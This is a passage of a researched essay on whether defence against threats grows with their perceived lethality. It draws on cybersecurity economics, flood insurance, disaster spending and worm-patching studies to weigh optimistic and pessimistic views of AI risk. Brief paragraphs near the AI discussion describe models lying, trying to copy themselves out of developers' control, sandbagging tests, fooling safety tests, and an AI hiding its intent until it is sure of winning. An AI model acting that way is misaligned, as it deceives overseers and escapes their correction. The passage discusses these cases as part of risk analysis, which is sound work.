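*Investing in Cybersecurity* notes that mathematicians have since extended the 37 per cent rule to many other curves, under conditions that Willemson's examples violate. The rule seems a reasonable guide where returns diminish smoothly, but nobody knows how many real defences behave that way. Willemson saw no reason to assume that either of Gordon and Loeb's families of curves described an actual threat.

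Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophes, which is a more serious limit for anyone interested in lethal threats. Their firm is risk-neutral, meaning it treats a 1 per cent chance of losing $100 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $1 million. That is a fair approximation for a stolen customer list but unrealistic for a loss that would ruin the firm, and they say the model isn't meant for national assets or other cases where a loss could be catastrophic. A decision-maker who fears ruin would spend more, and how much more depends on their aversion to risk. The model's spending ceiling therefore gives no reason to cap what a government spends on a threat to thousands of lives.

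The model also treats the attacker as fixed, but real attackers choose their targets and invest in their own tools. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) lets the attacker invest too, and finds that the defender's optimal spending is generally much higher than Gordon and Loeb's model predicts and can jump as the system's initial vulnerability changes. A firm that set its budget by the older model could be badly underprotected against attackers who improve, as attackers using AI have.

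### When other people bear the loss

A company chooses how well to protect its customers' data, but the customers suffer some of the harm if thieves take it. *Investing in Cybersecurity* handles such externalities by splitting the total loss into the firm's private loss and the loss to everyone else. A self-interested firm considers only its private loss when deciding how much to invest.

Suppose the potential loss is $100 million, of which the firm would bear $1 million and other people the rest. The firm spends as if only $1 million were at stake. On the slow curve described earlier, it spends $60,700 instead of $697,000, which raises the total residual loss from $707,000 to about $7.1 million. On the halving curve, it spends $51,200 instead of $117,600. That is only $66,400 less, but it raises the total residual loss from $14,400 to $1.4 million.

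Now suppose the attack becomes ten times more harmful to other people but no worse for the firm. The firm's managers may know about the increase and may regret it, but their spending doesn't change, so the elasticity of their defence to total harm is zero. Bob's view predicts a much stronger response.

Some of the harm does come back to the firm. Customers sue, and RAND's figures include the cost of responding to those lawsuits. Customers can also take their business elsewhere, though Romanosky cites surveys in which most consumers were satisfied with how companies responded to breaches.

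Outside pressure can make up some of the difference. Cyentia Institute found that the median loss from an incident at a retailer fell from $6.5 million in 2008 to $142,300 in 2024, while losses in most other industries rose or held steady. It suspects that the payment card industry's security rules and the introduction of chip cards limited how much data thieves could take. If so, retailers became safer partly because card companies required it. But the data can't confirm the cause, and they don't include what banks and cardholders lost.

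### When one firm's safety depends on another's

Computers on a shared network create a further problem, because a firm that protects itself can still catch an infection from one that does not. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) analyses this kind of situation, starting with airlines. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but a bomb may still arrive in a bag transferred from another airline.

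Two identical firms, A and B, share a network. An unprotected firm has a probability *p* of a direct infection, which would cost it *L*. Protection costs *c* and stops direct infections, but not infections from the other firm, which arrive with probability *q* if that firm is unprotected. A firm can suffer the loss only once.

If B has bought protection, A faces only the direct risk. Protection would save A *pL*, so A should buy it if *c* is less than *pL*.

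If B has not bought protection, A's expected loss is [*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*]*L* without protection and *qL* with it. Protection therefore reduces A's expected loss by *p*(1 − *q*)*L*, and A should buy it only if its price, *c*, is less than that. Protection is worth less to A when B is unprotected because it is wasted whenever the infection would have arrived through B anyway.

Suppose *p* is 20 per cent, *q* is 10 per cent, *L* is $1 million and protection costs $190,000. Protection cuts A's expected loss by $200,000 if B is protected but by only $180,000 if B is not, so A buys it only if B does. The same is true of B. Both firms might therefore buy protection for $190,000 each, or both might go without and face expected losses of $280,000 each. The second outcome is worse for both, but neither firm can improve on it alone, because buying protection while the other went without would raise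 its total expected cost to $290,000.

Kunreuther and Heal find that, across a wide range of costs and risks, identical firms can end up with either everyone investing or nobody investing. In some situations, a firm's incentive to invest approaches zero as the number of unprotected firms grows.

A large enough loss removes the trap. With *p*, *q* and *c* as above, two firms can get stuck only if *L* is between $950,000 and about $1.06 million. Below that range protection isn't worth buying even when the other firm has it, and above it each firm will buy protection whatever the other does. More neighbours widen the range considerably. If A had 20 unprotected neighbours, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of infecting it, A would buy protection on its own only if it faced a loss of at least about $7.8 million. But a threat a hundred times worse than the original would still be enough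 to make A buy it.

A larger loss leads the firms to invest only if the cost of protection stays fixed or grows more slowly than the loss. If a worm that does ten times the damage also costs ten times as much to stop, the firms are no more likely to invest than before.

The firm must also bear *L* itself, and it can bear only so much. A company that would go bankrupt after losing $50 million has no more financial reason to prevent a $5 billion disaster than a $50 million one. Some firms already face losses on this scale. Cyentia Institute found that losses from the costliest 5 per cent of incidents exceed the victim's yearly revenue. Once a threat is deadly enough to ruin the company, any additional harm falls entirely on people outside it. Managers may care about those people or fear prison, but the own-loss view gives them no other reason to respond.

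### Why a firm might wait to be attacked

Even a firm that bears all of its losses may be better off leaving some holes open until attackers find them. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) explains this without appealing to externalities or carelessness. In the paper's model, the firm knows what each defence costs but is unsure which attack would be cheapest for an attacker. The attacker knows this and uses the cheapest open attack as long as it is profitable. Each successful attack therefore gives the firm information about where it is weakest.

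In Böhme and Moore's main example, a firm has an asset worth $1 million and faces 25 possible attacks, any of which would cost it $25,000. If it knows exactly how difficult each attack is, it buys 11 defences at the start and nobody ever attacks. Böhme and Moore then make the firm moderately uncertain about the difficulty. If it has only one chance to buy defences, it buys 12, and attackers succeed in 2.4 per cent of rounds. If it can add defences later, it starts with nine and suffers attacks in 6.1 per cent of rounds. Despite the extra attacks, its return on security spending rises from 31 to 53 per cent, because it buys fewer unnecessary defences.

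At a higher level of uncertainty, a firm with only one chance to buy defences buys none and suffers an attack in every round. It has so little idea where to spend its money that no defence seems worth the price. A firm that can respond later buys seven defences at the start and suffers attacks in about 16 per cent of rounds. It is more willing to invest beforehand because it knows it can fix whatever it missed.

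Similarly, when British banks began requiring customers to enter a PIN for card payments, fraud in shops fell, as the banks had expected. But criminals moved faster than expected to purchases made without the card present and to cash machines abroad that lacked the new checks. Many banks then gave customers card readers that checked their PINs for online transactions. Protecting other transactions from the start would have been safer, but the banks would have had to guess which of many possible frauds would become common.

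On this account, a reported breach isn't proof of negligence, and a sensible firm will often spend more on defence after one. Records of data breaches can test whether firms do this. But Böhme and Moore count only the firm's private costs. They accept that waiting to invest may be good for the firm and bad for everyone else, in which case governments may need to intervene.

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) proves a stronger result in favour of reacting. It represents a computer system as a set of steps an attacker can take, such as breaking into a website and then moving to a database. The defender divides a fixed budget among the steps, and money spent on a step makes it more expensive for the attacker. Success is measured by the attacker's return, which is the reward from the attacks divided by their cost.

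The model's reactive defender starts with no knowledge of the system's weaknesses and gradually moves money towards the steps that attackers have used. Given enough rounds, it can hold the attacker's return arbitrarily close to what the best fixed defence would have allowed, even one planned with advance knowledge of every weakness. It also spends nothing on attacks that never happen.

The proof requires that the defender can move its budget around without penalty and that no single attack is catastrophic. Theft of credit card numbers meets the second condition, because the company survives and can use what it has learned. A defender that a single attack could destroy is closer to Böhme and Moore's firm with one chance to invest, which buys no protection if it is too uncertain. But that firm risked only $25,000 at a time, and a firm facing ruin might well buy some protection even if it had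 to guess where to put it.

The reactive defender also has to learn from the whole history of attacks, not just the latest one. In one of Barth and colleagues' examples, the best defence splits the budget equally between a website and the database behind it, which limits the attacker's return to 1. If the defender reacts to a theft from the database by moving the entire budget there, the attacker can break into the website at no cost.

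## The case that defence comes after the harm and then fades

Barth and colleagues' reactive defender does well because it learns from every past attack. Real people and governments may respond mainly to the most recent harm, and relax as the memory fades. If so, they build defences late, often against the wrong threat, and let them lapse before the next disaster.

### Dread and death counts

People judge danger by more than the number of deaths. The psychologist Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) reviews research that sorts the qualities that make a hazard seem risky into two groups. The first is dread, which is high when people see a hazard as involuntary, hard to control, potentially catastrophic or a threat to future generations. The second is unfamiliarity, which is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe, poorly understood by scientists or slow to show its effects. Sacramento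 State's *Honors 101*, course notes based on Slovic's article, gives nuclear power as an example of a dreaded hazard and X-rays as one that people don't dread. It gives genetically engineered food as an example of an unfamiliar hazard and bees as a familiar one.

In one of the surveys behind this work, Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups about 30 activities and technologies. Students and members of the League of Women Voters both rated nuclear power the riskiest, although they also expected it to cause the fewest deaths in an average year. Fear of a rare disaster explained only part of this gap between perceived risk and expected deaths.

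This damages Bob's view less than it may seem to, because perceived lethality includes the deaths a threat could cause in future, and catastrophic potential is one of the things people dread. Slovic's work suggests that a new, poorly understood and possibly catastrophic technology should alarm people early, which would help Bob's case on AI. But hazards that kill almost nobody may alarm people just as much. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) argue that psychological, social and cultural processes can amplify or weaken the public's response to a hazard. They wanted to explain why risks that experts consider minor often cause strong public concern and large economic effects.

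### What a year of life costs

If spending followed deaths closely, the last dollar spent on each kind of protection would save about the same amount of life. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected published estimates for 587 American measures. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved. The median was $19,000 per year of life for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxins. Toxins are often slow to do harm, and exposure to them is often invisible and involuntary, so the pattern fits Slovic's account, though the study did not test why the costs differed.

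In follow-up work, Tengs and John Graham, who supervised the research, estimated that moving existing money to the most cost-effective measures could save another 60,200 lives a year. Tengs later compared two measures in a report for the NCPA, an American think tank. Controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants were fully in force, at a cost of $5.4 million per year of life saved. Screening black newborns for sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder, cost $236 per year of life saved, yet a fifth of them went unscreened. Screening the rest would have cost about $45,000 a year and added 192 years of life.

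These figures show less about actual spending than they seem to, because many of the measures were never in force. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, points out that nine of the ten most expensive measures controlled toxins, and no agency had put any of those nine into force. The most expensive, at $99 billion per year of life saved, would have limited chloroform from paper mills, but nobody had proposed it as a rule. The follow-up work included 90 environmental measures, of which the Environmental Protection Agency had implemented only 11. Yet Tengs said that the calculation treated just 20 of the 185 measures as completely unused. It therefore counted money for at least 59 environmental measures that were never in force as available to move elsewhere. Tengs replied that, according to experts, companies might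 have adopted some of these measures anyway, but Heinzerling doubts that they would adopt such expensive controls voluntarily.

The criticism also gives the optimists some support. Regulators often rejected the most expensive measures because the benefits were too small. The NCPA report found no relationship between cost-effectiveness and implementation among 139 proposed regulations, but that finding depends partly on the disputed implementation data. The sickle cell comparison is harder to dismiss, and suggests that Americans were neglecting some very cheap ways to save lives.

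### Insurance after a flood

Flood insurance is a cleaner test of whether people respond to recent harm. American homeowners decide every year whether to buy it, and the federal government sets rates that don't rise after a flood. Most communities also have decades of flood records and detailed maps of the risk, so one more flood adds very little information about the chance of another, and a well-informed homeowner would hardly react to it.

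*Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2013) compared insurance policies per person before and after large floods between 1990 and 2007. Compared with the year before the flood, flooded communities had 8 per cent more policies in the year of the flood and 9 per cent more a year later. The increase then shrank steadily, and after nine years it was no longer distinguishable from zero. When another flood struck the same community, the pattern repeated.

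News coverage had a similar effect. Communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one increased their insurance by about a third as much as the flooded community did, and the effect lasted six years. The increase was just as large in places whose flood histories had little in common with the flooded community's, where the news was less relevant.

Gallagher found no measurable difference between people's responses to floods that cost more than the median of $20 per resident and their responses to floods that cost less. Bob would expect people to do more after a worse flood. But the measure of cost is crude, because it divides federal aid among everyone in the affected counties and so barely reflects how badly the flooded homes were damaged.

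Gallagher suggests that people either forget old floods or move away and are replaced by newcomers who never learned about them. Insurance take-up returned to normal faster in growing communities than in shrinking ones, but counties with more people moving in did not show a clearly different pattern. Turnover could have the same effect in a company or a ministry, as the people who lived through the last crisis leave.

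The results also fit poorly with the view that people simply protect themselves against their own losses. Homeowners bear much of the loss from a flood, and their risk is roughly the same one year before a flood as ten years after it, so this view predicts fairly steady demand for insurance. But insurance compensates for damage rather than preventing it, so people might be more persistent with defences that save lives.

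### What voters reward

Governments could make up for people's short memories by preparing on their behalf, if politicians had a reason to. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in American counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points there. Spending on preparation, such as flood defences, had no detectable effect on votes.

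The government's budget matched these incentives. Between 1985 and 2004, it spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparation. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparation prevented about $7 of damage within a single four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. These are averages over past projects, so the next project might prevent less damage, but it could prevent much less and still be worth the money.

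Their results also include something close to an elasticity of defence. When disaster damage in a county rose by 1 per cent, relief rose by 0.072 per cent. Taken literally, ten times the damage would bring about 18 per cent more relief. Spending on preparation did not respond measurably to damage. The relief figure probably understates how strongly governments respond to major disasters, because more than half of the observations had no federal relief spending and the damage estimates are rough. It also measures the response to past harm, whereas Bob is talking about harm people foresee.

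Preparation did increase after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the government greatly expanded its grants to fire departments, mostly with terrorism in mind. If these grants count as disaster preparation, spending rose from $1.75 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $3.55 in the three years before the next one. Without them, it fell from $1.59 to $0.53. By the time Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005, spending had shifted towards the most recent and vivid threat, even though floods and hurricanes remained as likely as before.

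It is less clear why voters ignore preparation. Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded relief only when it was paid directly to individuals, not when it went to shared needs such as clearing debris. People may simply like receiving money, whenever it comes. Healy and Malhotra also found that voters didn't reward preparation that began and ended within one presidential term, even though the president could easily have claimed credit for it.

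Voters may support preparation more than their past votes suggest. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) describes a study by Nicholas Short, Martin Gilens and Tali Mendelberg, who surveyed 3,000 Americans in 2021 and ran a follow-up in 2023. They found that 69 per cent preferred prevention and 20 per cent relief. Most also wanted to spend more on prevention even if it meant a sacrifice such as higher taxes. The researchers also studied referendums and concluded that people vote in line with these opinions. However, the first survey took place during a pandemic, when the case for prevention was unusually easy to see. Voters may also sincerely favour prevention but not notice which politicians funded it.

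The response to Covid-19 has so far followed the older pattern. Congress approved about $4.6 trillion to deal with the pandemic and its economic effects. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending $65 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for future pandemics, about 1.4 per cent of that sum, and the following year it asked for $88 billion over five years. Congress came nowhere near fully funding either plan. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, to develop mRNA vaccines, the type that had been quickest to produce against Covid-19. Fading memories were not the only cause, because the department's leaders distrusted the technology, but even after a million American deaths the projects did not have enough support to protect them.

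### The argument about AI

In *People will try to make ASI*, Alice cites nuclear close calls to dispute Bob's expectation that humanity will rise to the challenge. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided partly on instinct that it was a false alarm. The cause later turned out to be sunlight reflecting off clouds. Alice mentions about 20 other close calls. She concedes that countries have coordinated to some extent on nuclear weapons and are fairly committed to not using them, but thinks a competent response to such a lethal threat would have left less to luck.

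Alice expects AI to be harder to handle. It develops quickly, experts disagree about the danger, and it makes a lot of money until it goes wrong. People are used to machines being tools, so the danger is less obvious to them than the danger of bombs. They also get used to each new ability. Many now find it normal that AI can hold a fluent conversation or beat most people at competitive programming, and she expects the next advances to seem just as ordinary.

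Even clear evidence of danger might not produce more defence. Alice thinks governments and companies would treat it as a reason to build powerful AI before their rivals do. A developer that had invested heavily in a model would also be reluctant to throw it away. If a test found dangerous behaviour, the developer might keep training the model until the test no longer found it, which could just teach the model to fool the test. The developer would then have spent money on safety without reducing the harm.

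Alice also points to the poor record of safety rules so far. California did not adopt SB 1047, a proposed AI safety law. Matthew Barnett had cited an executive order as a sign that humanity was paying attention, but President Trump revoked it less than 15 months after it was issued. The revocation followed a change of president, though, so it doesn't show that the public had stopped worrying.

The chief executive of Google seems to agree with Bob. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), reports that he called the underlying risk of human extinction "actually pretty high" but argued that a higher risk would make people more likely to rally and prevent it. Yudkowsky and Soares think this leaves the problem to someone else. In their experience,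 people in the industry say that regulation will solve it, while policymakers in Washington often assume that the companies have their systems under control. An adviser told them in mid-2025 that most members of Congress didn't believe the companies were really trying to build superintelligence.

If each group expects the other to act, both can take the danger seriously and still do very little. An official who is convinced can't do much alone either. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, also from the supplement, says that various officials in Washington share the authors' concerns but can't solve the problem without many more, in the United States and abroad.

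Yudkowsky and Soares largely agree with Bob about how people would respond to a danger they believed was lethal. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* they predict that world leaders who expected superintelligence to kill them and their children would sincerely keep to a treaty against building it, but they doubt that leaders will come to believe this in time. They therefore disagree with Bob mostly about whether perceived lethality will rise to match the real danger.

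### When the first disaster is the last

The pessimistic argument about AI depends on the possibility that the first severe event will kill everyone or leave the survivors unable to regain control.

The LessWrong post *the lethal reality hypothesis* illustrates the point with the evolution of immune systems. Infections are frequent and usually survivable, and animals with better defences outlive the others, so protection improves over many generations. A species can't develop defences this way against a threat that wipes it out. James, the sceptical forecaster who compared humanity to an immune system, assumed that AI would harm people in ways they could survive and learn from.

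Suppose each severe AI accident has a 10 per cent chance of being unrecoverable. A society that reforms after its first accident has a 90 per cent chance of surviving to do so. One that reforms only after its third has a 73 per cent chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If half of all severe accidents were unrecoverable, the chances would be 50 and 12.5 per cent. Delay lowers the chance of survival in both cases, but when many accidents are unrecoverable, even a society that reforms after the first is in serious danger.

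Nobody knows the real proportion. Bob expects small catastrophes to come before large ones, as they do with most technologies. Alice replies that a sufficiently capable AI might behave well while people could still punish it, and act only when confident of winning. The most dangerous systems would then produce the fewest warnings. But an AI would need excellent judgement to hide its intentions perfectly and choose the right moment, and developers will probably build many systems that try this and fail before one that succeeds. Alice lists cases of AI models lying, trying to copy themselves out of a developer's control and deliberately underperforming on tests. She takes the muted reaction to these cases as proof that people will keep explaining the signs away. Bob could answer that the reaction was proportionate because none of the cases hurt many people.

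Commercial aviation shows that defence doesn't have to fade. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of being killed fell from about 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Investigators study each crash, and regulators turn many of their findings into rules that remain in force after the public has forgotten the accident. Homeowners, by contrast, have to decide each year whether to keep their flood insurance, which is why Gallagher suggests policies that last several years or renew automatically. Safeguards written into law or a company's routine procedures might last in the same way as aviation rules. But aviation had many crashes to learn from, and none threatened the survival of the industry or humanity.

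The year 2000 problem is a better example of defence that came first. The US Commerce Department estimated that American businesses and governments would spend about $100 billion fixing their computers, nearly all of it before the date that would have triggered the failures. Some countries that did much less also had little trouble, so part of the money was probably wasted. Still, organisations paid a great deal to prevent a disaster that had never happened. But they knew when it would happen, could test their own machines for the fault, and would have suffered many of the losses themselves. A company deciding whether to delay a powerful AI model has no such deadline, and its tests may not reveal the danger.

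## Whether worse worms bring faster patching

Someone who runs a computer with a known flaw is in much the same position as the organisations that prepared for the year 2000, because the fault is public and a fix is usually available. The difference is that nobody knows when, or whether, an attack will come. If Bob is right, people should patch sooner when a flaw is more dangerous, and those who have put it off should hurry once a worm starts to spread.

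### The Slapper worm

On 30 July 2002 the developers of OpenSSL announced a flaw that let an attacker take over a web server and released a fix the same morning. Every major supplier of open-source operating systems had an update ready within two days. In *Security Holes . . . Who Cares?*, the security researcher Eric Rescorla measured how quickly administrators installed the fix.

He took 10,000 random words from a dictionary file and searched Google for encrypted websites that contained them, which turned up 893 servers that advertised OpenSSL. Two administrators complained about the study, so he dropped their servers and followed the other 891. Twice a day he sent each server a message one byte longer than the software should have accepted. Repaired servers rejected the message, while vulnerable ones accepted it without being harmed.

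Administrators fixed 16 per cent of the servers within a day and a little over a fifth within a week. After two weeks more than two-thirds were still vulnerable, and after three weeks patching had almost stopped. Rescorla fitted this curve to the first four weeks:

*V* = 36*e*^(−0.11*t*) + 60

Here *V* is the percentage of servers still vulnerable and *t* is the number of days since the announcement. The first term, which halves about every six days, represents servers whose administrators were going to act but hadn't yet, and the 60 represents the rest.

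The Slapper worm appeared on 13 September, 45 days after the announcement, when almost 60 per cent of the servers were still vulnerable. It set off a second wave of patching with much the same shape as the first. Rescorla projected from three weeks of data that about a third of the servers would still be vulnerable when this wave ended.

The second wave is good evidence that defensive investment rises with perceived lethality. The patch was no easier to install on 14 September than on the 12th, and the servers were the same, but the danger had grown. Some administrators may have missed the first announcement, but news of the worm travelled through the same channels, so ignorance probably doesn't explain the whole wave. Rescorla thinks many administrators were waiting to see whether anyone would write a working attack. He suggests that administrators fell into three groups of roughly equal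 size: those who patch when they hear of a flaw, those who patch when attacks begin, and those who do nothing. He warns that this is one event and that testing the idea would require following other flaws.

The same study fits the proportional claim less well. The share of servers with a fix rose from about 40 to about 67 per cent, a factor of 1.7. If administrators thought the worm had made the flaw more than 1.7 times as dangerous, they responded less than proportionally. This is a harsh test, though, because the share could have grown by a factor of only 2.5 even if every server had been fixed.

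The evidence supports the sufficiency claim less well. The vulnerable share fell from 60 to about 33 per cent, so total expected loss would not have risen if the worm multiplied the risk to each vulnerable server by no more than 1.8. Before Slapper, somebody had to choose a server and attack it, whereas infected machines probed random addresses around the clock. The risk almost certainly rose by a factor of more than 1.8, at least for the Linux servers that Slapper could infect.

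Server owners who didn't patch put themselves at risk as well as others. An attacker in control of a server could deface the site, or steal the secret key that proved the site's identity and then impersonate it. Slapper also added infected servers to a network that could flood other people's websites with traffic, but that externality may not fully explain why owners didn't patch.

Administrators also made almost no use of the easiest defence, which was to switch off an outdated version of the encryption protocol. This closed the hole and took one line in a settings file and a restart. Almost no visitors still needed the old version. Yet administrators seem to have switched it off on no more than ten servers, and consistently on only five. If they had been weighing the danger against the effort of a fix, many should have chosen this one. The most likely explanation is that they didn't know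 about it, because more than 90 per cent of suppliers' notices failed to mention that only servers with the old version switched on were at risk.

### Donelan's 40/40 rule

In June 2004 a reader recommended Rescorla's paper on the mailing list of the North American Network Operators' Group, a forum for people who run large networks. Sean Donelan (2004) replied that the pattern was familiar and called it the 40/40 rule. By his account, owners patch about 40 per cent of vulnerable machines before an attack exists and about 40 per cent afterwards, and never patch the last 20 per cent. The figures might be 38 or 42, but the speed, severity and publicity of the attack hardly change them. About 60 per cent of vulnerable machines will still be unpatched when the attack arrives, whether the patch has been out for two weeks or six months.

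This would be bad news for Bob. People would respond to the existence of an attack, but their investment in defence would barely change with its severity. But the message contains no data or information on which attacks the rule came from, so the rule is best treated as an experienced practitioner's hypothesis.

Slapper fits the first half of the rule almost exactly, although it may have been one of the cases that inspired it. It fits the second half less well, because administrators fixed only about 27 per cent of the servers after the worm appeared. The claim about timing is also doubtful. On Rescorla's curve, 77 per cent of the servers were still vulnerable after one week, and the figure took about three weeks to settle near 60, so an earlier worm would have had more targets. Donelan's answer is that when attacks come sooner, the people who were going to patch anyway also patch sooner,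 but data on a single flaw can't show whether he is right.

Another participant explained the first 40 per cent differently. Valdis Kletnieks (2004) pointed out that an attacker who has privately discovered a flaw loses some of that advantage with every machine that gets a patch. Perhaps 40 per cent is the point at which attackers decide they might as well release what they have and take the credit. In that case the regularity would reflect the attackers' timing and reveal little about defenders.

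Rescorla disagreed. Patching of the OpenSSL flaw had levelled off after about 25 days, but Slapper didn't appear until day 45. Its author had nothing to gain by waiting the extra 20 days, and lost very little because hardly anyone was patching. This counts against Kletnieks's theory in Slapper's case, though other attackers may well watch the patching figures more closely.

### Code Red

The Code Red worm of 2001 is a better test of how people respond after an attack. The security company eEye announced a flaw in Microsoft's web server software on 18 June, and Microsoft released a patch on 26 June. The first version of the worm appeared on 12 July but spread slowly, because every copy worked through the same list of addresses. On 19 July a version without this mistake infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours.

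In *Code-Red* (2002), Moore, Shannon and claffy counted the victims by monitoring a large block of unused internet addresses. Nobody had a legitimate reason to contact those addresses, so a computer that repeatedly tried to was probably infected.

The worm was programmed to spread until the 19th of each month, attack the White House website from the 20th to the 28th, and then lie dormant until the 1st. Once researchers had analysed it, the owners of vulnerable computers could know that it would start spreading again on 1 August, a warning they did not usually get.

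From 24 July, Moore and colleagues tested 10,000 of the previously infected machines each day. The number of patched machines grew by an average of only 1.5 per cent a day in the last week of July, despite what they call unprecedented news coverage of the worm and its expected return. When the worm returned on 1 August, it infected about 275,000 computers in a day, more than three-quarters of the July total. Patching sped up only after that, with the patched share rising from 32 to 64 per cent. They concluded that "it seems to take a global, catastrophic incident" to make people respond to a known threat.

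This is strong evidence for the view that defence comes after the harm. A forecast of the exact day had much less effect than the event itself, even though every machine in the sample had already caught the worm once. Part of the increase may have been due to CodeRedII, a different worm that began to exploit the same flaw on 4 August. It was more dangerous to its victims because it left a backdoor that let anyone take control of the machine.

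Many owners probably didn't know they were at risk. The number of infected machines rose at around eight in the morning, local time, and fell in the evening. Companies normally leave web servers running all night, so Moore and colleagues suspect that many of the machines were office computers whose users didn't know that web server software was running on them. Bob's argument requires people to see the danger, so it wouldn't apply to these users.

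Even owners who knew had little to fear for themselves. Restarting the computer removed the original worm (though not the flaw), and the main direct damage was a message on some websites. The traffic the worm generated harmed other people and crashed some routers and printers that it couldn't infect. The owners' slow response therefore also fits the own-loss view.

Patching also varied widely between groups facing the same worm with the same patch. By 14 August, owners had patched 66 per cent of the infected machines in Britain and 60 per cent in the United States, but only 20 per cent in South Korea and 13 per cent in China. Moore and colleagues blame poor communication with countries where people don't speak English. On university networks the figure was 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for addresses ending in .com.

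Because the sample contained only infected machines, it can't show how many owners had patched before the worm arrived, but it does allow a test of the second half of Donelan's rule. If 60 per cent of machines are vulnerable when an attack begins and owners later patch 40 of those 60, two-thirds of the vulnerable machines eventually get a patch. The table compares this prediction with the results for the two worms.

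| | Donelan's rule | Slapper | Code Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch available before the worm | Makes no difference | 45 days | 16 days before the first version, 23 before the fast one |
| Patched before the worm, out of all vulnerable machines | 40% | About 40% | Not measured |
| Patched after the worm, out of all vulnerable machines | 40% | About 27% | Not measured |
| Never patched, out of all vulnerable machines | 20% | About 33% (projected) | Not measured |
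| Patched after the worm, out of machines still open when it arrived | 67% | About 45% | 64% |
| Estimated damage | Makes no difference | No estimate in the study | More than $2.6 billion, including later strains |

The response to Code Red came very close to the prediction, while the response to Slapper fell well short. But the two worms attacked different software with different kinds of users, and neither study followed its machines long enough to show that the remaining owners would never act.

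Damage estimates also can't settle whether worse worms bring faster patching, because the damage depends partly on how quickly people patch. If everyone had patched their servers in June 2001, Code Red would have done almost no harm. A list of the most destructive worms will therefore include many cases of slow patching, even if people usually patch dangerous flaws quickly.

### Later worms and the worst case

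Worms kept succeeding weeks or months after patches were available. Microsoft fixed the flaw that Conficker used about four weeks before that worm appeared in November 2008. It fixed the flaw behind WannaCry 59 days before the outbreak of 12 May 2017. WannaCry locked victims' files and demanded a ransom, disrupting hospitals across England and making headlines around the world. Yet 46 days later NotPetya used the same flaw and caused $10 billion in damage, by the White House's estimate.

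NotPetya could also steal passwords and use them to infect computers that already had the patch, so one unpatched machine could expose an entire company. Kunreuther and Heal describe this problem, in which one party's protection is worth less when its neighbours have none. The losses from NotPetya therefore show that enough machines were open for the worm to spread, but they are a poor guide to how many people had ignored the warning from WannaCry.

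These worms were mild compared with what was possible. In 2004 the researchers Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson considered what a well-funded attacker could do if they wanted to cause damage rather than become famous. According to Redmond Channel Partner (2004), they imagined a worm that corrupted files, wiped disks and overwrote the BIOS, the built-in program that starts a computer. They checked the manuals for seven BIOS systems and two motherboards and found that software could overwrite all of them on their default settings. Using fairly cautious assumptions, they speculated that such a worm could plausibly cause $50 billion or more in direct economic damage.

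That is about 19 times the estimate for Code Red. Administrators who expected a worm to destroy their machines might patch much faster than those who expected only to restart them. The studies of Slapper and Code Red can't rule this out, because neither worm was nearly that destructive.

### Official lists of exploited flaws

Attackers never use most flaws, so waiting for some sign of danger can be sensible. Since 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has published a list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) explains that CISA adds a flaw only if there is clear evidence of real attacks and a fix or some other clear instruction to follow. A 2021 directive typically gave federal civilian agencies two to three weeks to deal with each new entry. Other organisations can use the list as they like. The list is reactive,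 since somebody has to suffer an attack before a flaw can appear on it.

The fall in repairs that Verizon reported in 2026 concerned the flaws on this list. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* adds that the median organisation had 16 of them to fix in 2025, up from 11 a year earlier. The share of breaches that began with an exploited flaw rose from 20 to 31 per cent, counting only breaches where investigators knew how the attacker got in. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that exploited flaws were a more common way in than stolen login details for the first time in the Verizon report's 19 years.

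The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records, which Abbasi (2026) describes more fully in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. Qualys counts each flaw on each machine separately and checks how many remain open 28 days after CISA lists the flaw. The table shows the totals in millions, and the number fixed is calculated from the other figures.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
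|---|---|---|---|
| Listed flaws across all machines | 69 | 296 | 527 |
| Fixed within 28 days of listing | 38 | 216 | 343 |
| Still open after 28 days | 31 (45%) | 80 (27%) | 184 (35%) |

Between 2022 and 2025 the number of flaws grew by a factor of 7.7 and the number of prompt repairs by a factor of 9.1. The elasticity of prompt repairs with respect to flaws was therefore about 1.08, so repairs grew slightly more than proportionally. In the last of those years they didn't quite keep pace, with an elasticity of about 0.8. Over the full period, the number of flaws still open after four weeks grew almost sixfold, so the sufficiency claim fails unless the average open flaw had become much less harmful.

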